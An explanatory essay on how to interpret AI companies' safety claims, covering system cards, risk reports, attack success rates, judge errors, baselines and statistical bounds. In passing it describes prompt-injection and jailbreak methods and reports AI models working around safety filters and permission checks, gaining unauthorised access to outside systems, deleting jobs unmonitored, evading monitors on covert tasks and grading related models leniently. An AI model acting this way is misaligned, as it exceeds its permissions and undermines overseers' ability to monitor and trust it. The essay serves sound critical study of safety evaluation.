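# How to read AI companies' safety claims: metrics, baselines, attack budgets, scope and hedges

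## Safety claims and the documents that make them

A safety claim is a published statement that an AI system is safe, adequately protected, or below some level of danger. AI companies make such claims regularly, and regulators, customers and journalists rely on them because few people outside the companies can repeat the underlying tests.

One example is in the opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model that the company published in September. On alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, Anthropic wrote, "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low."

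A reader who starts there cannot tell whether "low" means, say, one chance in a hundred or one in a million, or whether it covers a year or the life of the model. Nor can they tell whether the rating rose because the models became more dangerous or because Anthropic became less sure of them. About forty pages later, the company explains that it raised the rating in August because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one. The rating covers the company's models as a group.

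Anthropic had already changed its label for this risk in the *System Card* (2026) for the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, correcting "low" to "very low" on 25 June. Five days later it also rated the risk "very low" for Claude Sonnet 5, but noted in that model's *System Card* (2026) that the risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so one label can cover several levels of risk.

### The documents

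The oldest of the documents is the model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in 2019. They wanted developers to attach a short record to each trained model, so that engineers could judge whether the model suited their purpose and people affected by it could understand it or seek a remedy. A page or two would be enough, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). Mitchell and colleagues were concerned more with fairness than with catastrophe. As *EvalCards* (2025) points out, their template includes ethical considerations but has no dedicated structure for safety tests and risk assessments.

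A system card is the much longer document that a company now publishes with a new model, for researchers, officials and business customers. According to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, however, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US federal agency, uses the term for disclosures about a whole system, often one with several models and other components. In practice, each company decides what to include. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 described a product in which a router passes requests to different models, while Anthropic's cards cover a model's abilities, its safeguards and the decision to release it. Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long, and the company ran most of the tests itself.

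A company writes its safety framework ahead of any particular model. In it, the company names the abilities it would consider dangerous, sets thresholds for them, and commits to steps it will take when a model crosses one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve leading companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

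A periodic risk report covers all of a company's models at one date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one kept for internal use. Its case on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents at length, was sceptical of such reports at first. He explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

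Companies write the launch announcement, the shortest of the documents, for customers and the press. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for instance, Anthropic said that "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" allow it to offer Fable 5.2 to all users. The safety researcher Lawrence Chan looked at several announcements in 2024 and found, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, that the headline claims often mislead but the specific benchmark figures are almost always correct.

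A reader can trace a claim back through these documents. The announcement summarises the system card. The card updates the conclusions of the latest risk report, and the company compares the conclusions of both with the thresholds in its framework.

Some of these documents now have a legal basis in California and the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report can be part of a system card. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risk. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice send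 the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model, but the public may see only a summary of these. Both regimes determine which models are covered partly by the amount of computation used in training, which must be more than 10²⁶ operations in California and 10²⁵ in the EU, as Vishwarupe and colleagues note. Neither regime requires a launch announcement or a model card in the 2019 form, and Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own policy.

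### Basic terms

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, using a set procedure and scoring method. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. Teams traditionally did this to find weaknesses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that teams increasingly use it to produce numbers, usually the share of attacks that a judge counted as successful.

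A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some are crude, such as an instruction to start the answer with an agreeable phrase, or a forbidden request written in a code that the model can read but a filter may miss.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. An AI agent is a model that can take actions such as browsing or sending email. If an agent is helping a traveller, for example, a hotel's web page might contain an invisible instruction to forward the traveller's messages to a stranger, and the traveller would see nothing odd.

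A safeguard is anything a company adds to a model to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Fable 5.1 also guards against cyberattacks with a probe that screens the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. If the exchange is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with some of these safeguards relaxed for customers Anthropic has vetted.

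### From a number to a verdict

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft use a hypothetical medical trial to separate three statements that readers easily confuse. Researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one and follow them for three years. The survival rate is 40% on the standard treatment and 65% on the new one. The statement that the survival rate was higher on the new treatment is descriptive. It concerns only these patients, and it is true if the researchers counted correctly.

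The claim that the new treatment would save more lives among patients in general is inferential, so the size of the trial matters. Suppose each group had 20 patients, and 13 survived on the new treatment and 8 on the old. An approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well, would run from 5 percentage points in favour of the old treatment to 55 in favour of the new. With 200 patients in each group and the same survival rates, it would run from about 16 to 34 points in favour of the new. But if the researchers had enrolled only young patients, adding more of them would not show whether the treatment works for older people.

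Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluative claim. Statistics alone cannot settle it, because someone has to decide that three-year survival is the outcome that matters and how to weigh it against side effects or cost.

The biological section of Anthropic's September card also moves from description to inference to judgement. Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221, is description. From this and other tests, Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. That is an inference from exam questions and exercises to what would happen in a laboratory. The company then judged that its protections make catastrophic risk of this sort low, "but still not negligible". No test produces that judgement, because it depends on how many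 people would try, how well the filters work against them, and how much risk one is prepared to call low.

Critics often question a company's overall verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November models fall short of the next biological threshold, and thinks the company's decisions are good most of the time. But he asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold. If nobody set that score in advance, outsiders may be able to check the results but not the verdict. A company can fairly reply that doctors also weigh several tests without a formula, but unlike most doctors, it has a financial interest in the verdict.

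### What claims are about

Safety claims also differ in subject, and four kinds cover most of them.

In some safety claims, a company says its model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. A claim like this fails if someone gets better results from the model than the testers did.

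Some safety claims assert that a model's safeguards hold. Anthropic, for example, says its evidence suggests that jailbreaking the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Such a claim could prove wrong if an attacker has more time, skill or luck than the red team had.

Claims about behaviour concern what the model does without a malicious user. Anthropic monitored its staff's internal use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. It found no long-term strategic deception. However, a model that hid its misconduct well would leave the same clean record as one that behaved. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks unnoticed, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

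Finally, a company may claim that it followed a process, such as testing before release, bringing in outside evaluators or publishing the report its policy promised. Outsiders can often verify these claims without access to the model. But they are the weakest evidence about whether a system is dangerous, because a company can follow its process fully and still release an unsafe system.

The kinds of safety claim depend on one another. Anthropic says in the September card that when it already has the relevant mitigations in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is sensible, and it means the argument depends entirely on the safeguards. "Low rather than very low" is an evaluative claim about behaviour, so it relies on the kind of evidence that is hardest to collect and the step that is hardest to check.

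### What an outsider would need

Vishwarupe and colleagues, at Oxford, describe what a researcher would need in order to check a claim and what companies typically withhold. They group claims by the kind of test or summary behind them, and their example claims are illustrations.

| Claim type | Illustrative claim | Needed to check it | Typically missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public test | Prompts, judging procedure, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
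| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% | Training settings, the reward model that scored answers, test pipeline, original model | Reward model and pipeline |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no added help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above a threshold | Protocol, threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
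| Controllability | A model trained on written principles refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, text of the principles, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method, independent access, testers from outside the company |

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that safety claims reverse the usual rule in machine learning, that the more a result matters, the more its authors must disclose. They call this an "evidential inversion". A standard paper on image recognition comes with code, model weights and a fixed test set, so a stranger can rerun it. Companies tend to report a safety evaluation as one summary figure and a red-team finding as prose without a protocol. For conclusions about systemic risk, the researchers find almost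 nothing that an outsider could trace. They cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 points out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Claude Mythos Preview, which they consider the most cooperative case available, was released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and two independent evaluations, but outsiders still cannot reproduce its safety claims.

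The ranking of the five classes of claim is based on their judgement, not on a count of published claims. Part of the pattern would remain even if companies published everything, because a conclusion about risk to society combines dozens of tests with a good deal of judgement, and nobody could rerun it as they would an image classifier. The argument is stronger for the individual tests behind such a conclusion, where a missing prompt set or scoring rule stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Even when these are available, rerunning a test with the same faulty judge will reproduce the error.

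### The secrecy objection

An obvious reply is that some test materials are too dangerous to publish. Questions that measure whether a model can help to build a pathogen might teach somebody how to build one, and a list of working jailbreaks is useful mainly to people who want to use them. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this. Their proposal, which applies to papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, ties the strength of a claim to the access that authors give:

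- **Public.** By default, authors release their prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and may claim whatever the results support.
- **Controlled.** If release would create a material risk, they show the materials in confidence to a panel or to approved auditors, and publish a summary with reasons for what they left out. The claim then has strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted.** If even confidential review is impossible, they may mention the result as context. They may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

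Confidential review has precedents. Ethics boards read patients' records without publishing them, and security researchers report software flaws to response teams before the public learns of them. The difficulty is finding reviewers, because few people are qualified and many of those have ties to the companies. The proposal would therefore exclude anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the previous five years and would start with at most five papers per conference cycle.

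A larger difficulty is that NeurIPS can set terms only for papers that companies choose to submit. Anthropic made its claims about Mythos 5.1 in a system card that no conference reviewed. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true for their research papers, but companies don't need peer review to announce a launch.

Something close to the controlled tier already exists outside the conferences. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the conclusion that risk from AI-automated research was very low. The terms of these reviews vary a good deal. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk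 Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, Anthropic also supplied extensive unpublished data, and METR had the right to disclose whether the company had made redactions. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5, one of those models, had not.

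## Metrics: what was counted and who judged it

Much of the evidence that companies and their reviewers argue over consists of percentages. A percentage has a numerator, the events counted, and a denominator, the cases in which those events could have occurred. In safety testing it also has a judge, the person or program deciding which cases belong in the numerator. A published figure may leave out any of the three.

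An attack success rate depends heavily on its denominator. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers usually compute a share of attack goals, not of attacks as the name suggests, and may count a goal as achieved if any one of many attempts worked. In its September card, Anthropic reports a rate per attempt and a rate per scenario. In one test, the scenarios were 14 computer tasks, and an attacker had 200 attempts at each. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five against Claude Opus 5, another recent model (0.18%), so Fable 5.1 looks safer by attempts. But Fable 5.1's two failures came in different tasks, while all five of Opus 5's came in one, so Fable 5.1 looks worse by tasks, at 2 of 14 against 1 of 14. Anthropic attributes the difference in attempts to noise, which is plausible. If seven successes fell at random on two equally robust models, a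 split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) involves a similar choice, because it reports factual accuracy both per claim and per response. In conversations like those that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. For example, if an older model makes ten claims per response and gets 5% of them wrong, about 40% of its responses will contain an error. A newer model that gets only 4% wrong but makes twelve claims per response will still have an error in about 39% of them. The per-claim figure is more useful for checking a single fact, while someone relying on the whole answer needs the per-response figure.

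### The judge

Nobody can read tens of thousands of transcripts, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. It can make two kinds of mistake. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Let *a* be the true success rate. Out of all attacks, the judge correctly counts a share of TPR × *a* and wrongly counts a share of FPR × (1 − *a*), so on average the reported figure will be:

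expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two systems that are equally easy to attack. For both, the true rate is 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time. With 100 attacks on each system, the counts are as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 50 | 50 |
| Successes the judge counted | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
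| Attacks that failed | 50 | 50 |
| Failures the judge counted as successes | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Reported success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

System B looks 14 points less safe only because of the judge's errors. Running a million attacks would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias, and knowing that the judge is 80% accurate isn't enough to correct it. A reader who knew both of the judge's error rates for each system could calculate the true attack success rate, *a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 0.5 in both columns. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's errors separately for each model.

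Judges sometimes count harmless responses as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team that noticed its judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In another study, the judge counted some answers as harmful even though they contained only an end-of-text marker.

A model acting as judge may also favour related models. Anthropic used Mythos 5 as the judge in its automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour. Anthropic tests its models for this bias, and found that Mythos 5.1 was the first since Claude Opus 4.7 to grade transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Some tests can avoid this problem. Anthropic's browser tests use an ordinary program to check whether the injected instruction was carried out, which leaves less room for interpretation.

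Companies sometimes publish a judge's error rates. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate its own conversations for possible misuse. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another AI system, so the true-positive rate could be higher or lower. Suppose 1,000 conversations were harmful and the stronger classifier caught 800 of them. Self-assessment would flag 624 of those, but it might flag none or all of the other 200, so its true-positive rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

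The 1% false-positive rate matters more when misuse is rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, a judge with a true-positive rate of 78% would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag almost 10,000. That may be acceptable for a first screen, which is how Anthropic uses the method. But anyone who treated the flags as a count of misuse would estimate that 1.1% of conversations were harmful, when the true figure was 0.1%.

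### Harmful prompts that were harmless

The denominator can include cases that don't belong there. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 prompts that another team had written to break AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the judge in that team's study counted 31% to 52% of the prompts as successes, depending on the model, and more than 80% in some categories. The models had often done nothing wrong. One of the "harmful" prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

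Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original team had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time against two OpenAI models, despite the company's explicit ban. A strict reader of the policy could count the borderline prompts as violations and defend part of that result. Still, a model could improve its score on such a test by refusing reasonable requests.

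OpenAI found a similar fault in one of its own tests. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, so it left the score in the table and added a note. The score for extremism also fell, from 1.000 to 0.925, but has no note. OpenAI says the declines in most categories are not statistically significant, but it doesn't say which ones are significant or how many prompts each category contained. A company has more reason to look for bad prompts behind a poor score than behind a good one, so it helps to know whether the company checked both.

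### Scores and failures

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 against known prompt injections in connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. Its reported score for resisting them was 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, which is about eighteen times as high, even though the drop in the score looks small. A ratio alone can exaggerate a change when the starting rate is tiny, so a reader needs both rates.

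OpenAI published the two scores without commenting on the fall or giving the number of trials. If each trial was pass or fail, a rounded score of 0.998 requires at least about 400 trials, because one failure in a smaller set would give a lower score. With 400 trials, GPT-5.4 Thinking would have failed once and GPT-5.5 about fifteen times. That difference is too large to attribute to chance if the trials were independent, but they may not have been, since many could be variants of a few attacks. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objected that OpenAI had not described exactly what it was measuring, and thought 99.8% far too high for a realistic test.

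OpenAI's 0.963 is not directly comparable with the 31.5% that Anthropic published the same spring for Claude Opus 4.8, as VentureBeat, a technology news site, explained. Anthropic's figure is the share of attacks in a web browser that succeeded without safeguards, while OpenAI's is a resistance score, equivalent to a 3.7% attack success rate. After that conversion, GPT-5.5 appears more than eight times as safe, but the tests were different. OpenAI used known attacks on connectors, whereas Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack a browser agent in 129 web environments. Anthropic's figure fell to 0.5% with its safeguards on, which would reverse the ranking but still not make the comparison valid.

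### What zero failures proves

In the same browser test, with safeguards on and extended thinking off, no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of the 129 environments. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance to 0.05 and solve for *p*, which gives about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. This is known as the rule of three. For 129 environments it gives about 2.3%, so even if an attack could work in one environment out of 43, the test would have about a 5% chance of finding no failures.

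Anthropic's red-teamers made ten tries in each environment, or 1,290 in total. Counting every try as a separate trial would give a much better bound, 0.23%, but only if the tries were independent. Ten tries on the same web page share the page and the task, so if something about either makes the attack fail once, it will probably fail the other nine times too.

The September results for Fable 5.1 show how strong this effect can be. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 browser attacks succeeded, or 2.64%. All 29 successes occurred in 10 of the 110 environments, though they would have been spread over about 26 if the attempts had been independent. With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards for this setting, no attacks succeeded, and the cautious upper bound for that result is 3/110, or 2.7%. That bound applies only to environments and attacks like the ones Anthropic chose.

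Anthropic reports two more attack success rates of zero for Fable 5.1, both from tests on coding agents. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that the model answered itself in one test, or in the 2,826 it answered in another with a stronger attacker. The rule of three would give upper bounds of 0.8% and 0.1%, but it assumes independent requests, and both sets came from the same 40 scenarios. Both sets were also filtered. In the first test, a cyber classifier had diverted to Opus 4.8 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and those that remained may have been the least dangerous. The success rate over all attempts in that test was 9.26%.

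### Rates and counts

A low rate can also mean a large number of events. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around restrictions in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (single outputs). That is fewer than 100 cases if the company monitored a million completions, and fewer than 100,000 if it monitored a billion. Anthropic doesn't give the number of monitored completions in the card's summary or its section on monitoring.

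Completions are also small units. If an agent needed 200 completions to finish a task, and incidents occurred independently in 0.01% of completions, about 2% of tasks would include at least one incident.

"Fewer than" gives only an upper limit, so the true figure could be 0.009% or a hundredth of that. Anthropic had used the same phrase for Opus 5, whose rate it called comparable to Mythos 5's. A reader cannot tell from the phrase whether the behaviour became more or less common, but Anthropic says separately that Fable 5.1's rate is probably lower than Mythos 5's.

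A claim about "monitored" traffic also depends on how much of the traffic is monitored. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, the monitors cover every extended-thinking output from common agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools and about 0.02% of most of the rest. The blogger notes that all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its alignment rating came from traffic sampled at 0.2%. If such traffic contained ten incidents, random sampling at that rate would have about a 2% chance of catching at least one.

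Uneven sampling can also distort the overall rate. A company might read all of one million completions and find 10 incidents, then read 0.2% of another ten million from a riskier source, or 20,000, and find 20 incidents. Combined, that is 30 incidents in 1.02 million monitored completions, or 0.003%. But the 20 incidents imply about 10,000 in the riskier traffic, so the rate over all the traffic is about 0.09%, roughly thirty times higher. A company can correct for this by weighting its samples, and readers should look for a statement that it did.

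Some events are never counted. The blogger describes an internal case in which an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs while running outside the monitoring system. Anthropic's staff learned of it because the jobs were missing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports how many transcripts the company searched. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incidents as serious. The rate fell from one incident in 47,000 transcripts to one in 120 million, although the number of incidents had risen from three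 to four. Most of the added transcripts came from a much wider range of work, where such an incident may have been far less likely. Anthropic reported the counts and did not promote the rate. Even so, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the first search covered.

OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would be marked as potentially breaking its harassment policy before other safeguards acted. To get this figure, it took recent ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.5 write new final replies, and labelled them automatically. The rate equals 560 turns per million, but OpenAI does not give the total number of turns. If the labelling program wrongly flagged just 0.05% of harmless replies, those errors could account for nearly the whole figure. OpenAI calls the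 method experimental and warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to its limit that it can no longer separate them. On OpenAI's prompt-injection test, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.649 and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.971, a gap so wide that about 20 independent trials of each model would usually reveal it. Near the top of the scale, a tester would need about 23,000 trials of each model to tell a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% with similar confidence.

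Companies then have to write harder tests. OpenAI introduced its current test of disallowed content because the earlier one had become "relatively saturated", and built it around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Scores are lower as a result, and OpenAI warns that error rates on this test do not represent average use. GPT-5.5's score of 0.822 for harassment therefore does not mean that 18% of ordinary replies are abusive. Readers also cannot combine scores from the old and new tests into one trend.

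Whether a test is saturated can depend on what the tester counts. In Anthropic's test with the stronger coding attacker, the attacker succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios, both against Opus 5 with thinking on and against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking off. The two models have the same result when counted by scenario, but the attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5 and 40% of attempts against Sonnet 5.

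A saturated test can leave it unclear how dangerous a model is. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced training to refuse harmful requests could run a deceptive campaign on simulated social media. Its median scores in two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and because Claude simulated the targets, so the scores do not show whether the model could persuade real people.

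The second reason is stronger than saturation, because the threshold depends partly on whether people come to trust the model and keep the beliefs it gave them. A score near the ceiling doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, but that is no reason to think the ability is smaller than the score suggests. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic evaluation.

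## Baselines: what the result is compared with

A baseline is the result that a company compares its reported result with. An attack success rate of 3% is an improvement if the previous model's rate was 30% and a setback if it was 0.3%. Companies mostly use five baselines, each to answer a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company's previous model | Did this release make things better or worse? | Whether either model is safe |
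| A rival's model | Which product does better on this test? | Whether either is good enough to use |
| The same model without safeguards | How much do the safeguards help? | How much risk remains with them on |
| People without AI | Does the model change what people can do, or do a job more safely than they would? | How many people would use it, and for what |
| Tools already available | What does this release add to what anyone can already get? | How dangerous the existing tools are |

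The same result can sound alarming or reassuring depending on the baseline. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that the model manipulated people more effectively than a baseline without generative AI, but with "no significant uplift versus prior models". The comparison with prior models shows whether the new release is more manipulative than earlier ones, but only the comparison with the non-AI baseline shows whether such models can manipulate people at all. A company that published only the comparison with prior models could leave the impression that they can't.

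For biology and chemistry, Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with tools already available. It found the model's answers accurate but low in novelty "relative to what is already available on the web", according to The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform*. Companies also compare models with human experts in weapons-related tests. The baseline of available tools changes over time. If every company measures its model against what its rivals have already released, each release makes the next one look less harmful, even while the total danger grows.

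### Why "safer than the last model" sets no limit on risk

A company that calls its new model safer than the old one has told readers only that the failure rate fell. Even if the company adds that the rate halved, readers can't tell whether it fell from 40% to 20% or from 0.004% to 0.002% without knowing the old rate.

Even with the failure rates of both the old and new models, a reader doesn't know how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how much people use the model. If the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5% while use grows from one million requests to five million, the number of failures rises from 10,000 to 25,000. Each failure may also do more damage if the new model can send email or run code and the old one could only write text.

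Comparisons with and without safeguards have the same limit, since safeguards can lower the success rate of attacks and still leave it high. In one test, attackers tried to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that by the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

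Relative claims can also hide a slow decline. In this invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 2% of test prompts. The company then releases five successors, each 10% worse than the one before, and calls each of them "similar" to its predecessor:

| Release | Harmful answers | Change from previous release | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00% | | |
| 1 | 2.20% | +10% | +10% |
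| 2 | 2.42% | +10% | +21% |
| 3 | 2.66% | +10% | +33% |
| 4 | 2.93% | +10% | +46% |
| 5 | 3.22% | +10% | +61% |

If each release is 10% worse than the one before, the fifth is about 61% worse than the original, because the increases multiply (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). The company need not have been dishonest. It would need about 80,000 independent trials of each model to reliably distinguish a rate of 2.0% from 2.2%, so each decline would look like noise in a test of ordinary size. About 2,700 trials of each would be enough to distinguish the fifth release from the original, but somebody would have to compare those two directly.

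An outsider would find it hard to check for such a drift in Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line of models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists five main Flash releases between December 2025 and September 2026. *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* compares the first with Gemini 2.5 Flash, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares the second with the first, and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) compares the third with the second. On the main test of text safety, where lower is better, the scores fell by 3.1, 3.9 and 1.35 percentage points respectively.

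Those are improvements, so Google's models were not following the invented pattern. But a reader cannot add these improvements up, because Google warns that it has revised its tests and that results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash also give only the differences, not the scores. i-SCOOP's *Gemini 3.8 Flash brings near-frontier reasoning to a workhorse model* reports that the fifth release, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was "similar" to 3.7 Flash in overall safety and slightly worse in languages other than English.

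A company can prevent undetected drift by keeping one old model in every comparison. Google does something like this for its danger thresholds. The model cards for Gemini 3.5 and 3.6 Flash both refer to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had tested and found below every threshold. Google DeepMind argues that 3.6 Flash is unlikely to cross a threshold either, because it has no "material increases in performance" over 3.1 Pro in the areas Google's framework covers.

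This reasoning is sound if the two models are close in those areas. One of those areas is machine-learning research, and in the card's benchmark table, 3.6 Flash scores 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, while 3.1 Pro scores 42.6%. Google may have more specific tests on which the two models perform similarly, but the card doesn't include them.

### Prompt injection at Google and Meta

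In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) call Gemini 3 Google's "most secure model yet" and say it shows "increased resistance to prompt injections". They don't say which model they compared it with, which attacks they used or how large the increase was. If attackers had succeeded 60% of the time against the old model and 58% against the new one, the claim of increased resistance would still be true. Six months earlier, Google DeepMind (2025) had called Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date". Neither statement gives an attack success rate.

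Neither Google's launch announcement, which has little room for test results, nor its model card gives a figure for prompt injection. Google does admit in the card that jailbreaks remain "an open research problem".

Meta's claim for LlamaFirewall, a free set of filters for AI agents, is much easier to assess. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, prompt injections succeeded 17.6% of the time without the filters and 1.75% with them. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, the test covered ten models. The baseline is the same agents without the filters, so the difference can be credited to LlamaFirewall. Because both rates are given, a reader can see that the filters cut the success rate by 90% and that about one attack in 57 still succeeded.

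The 90% would not necessarily hold for another agent, because unprotected models differ widely in how often attacks succeed against them. In *Kairos* (2026), attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 47% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4.1. A detector cut that rate to 9.5%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack also fell from 82.7% to 40.1%. Attack rates alone would not have shown this drop.

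*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that two current models resisted every attack without any added defence, in 20 trials each on AgentDojo's banking tasks, so a defence had no successful attacks to reduce. Zero in 20 is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 14%. One defence raised the number of successful attacks on one of the models from zero to two in 20. Another kept the number at zero but blocked a legitimate payment, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

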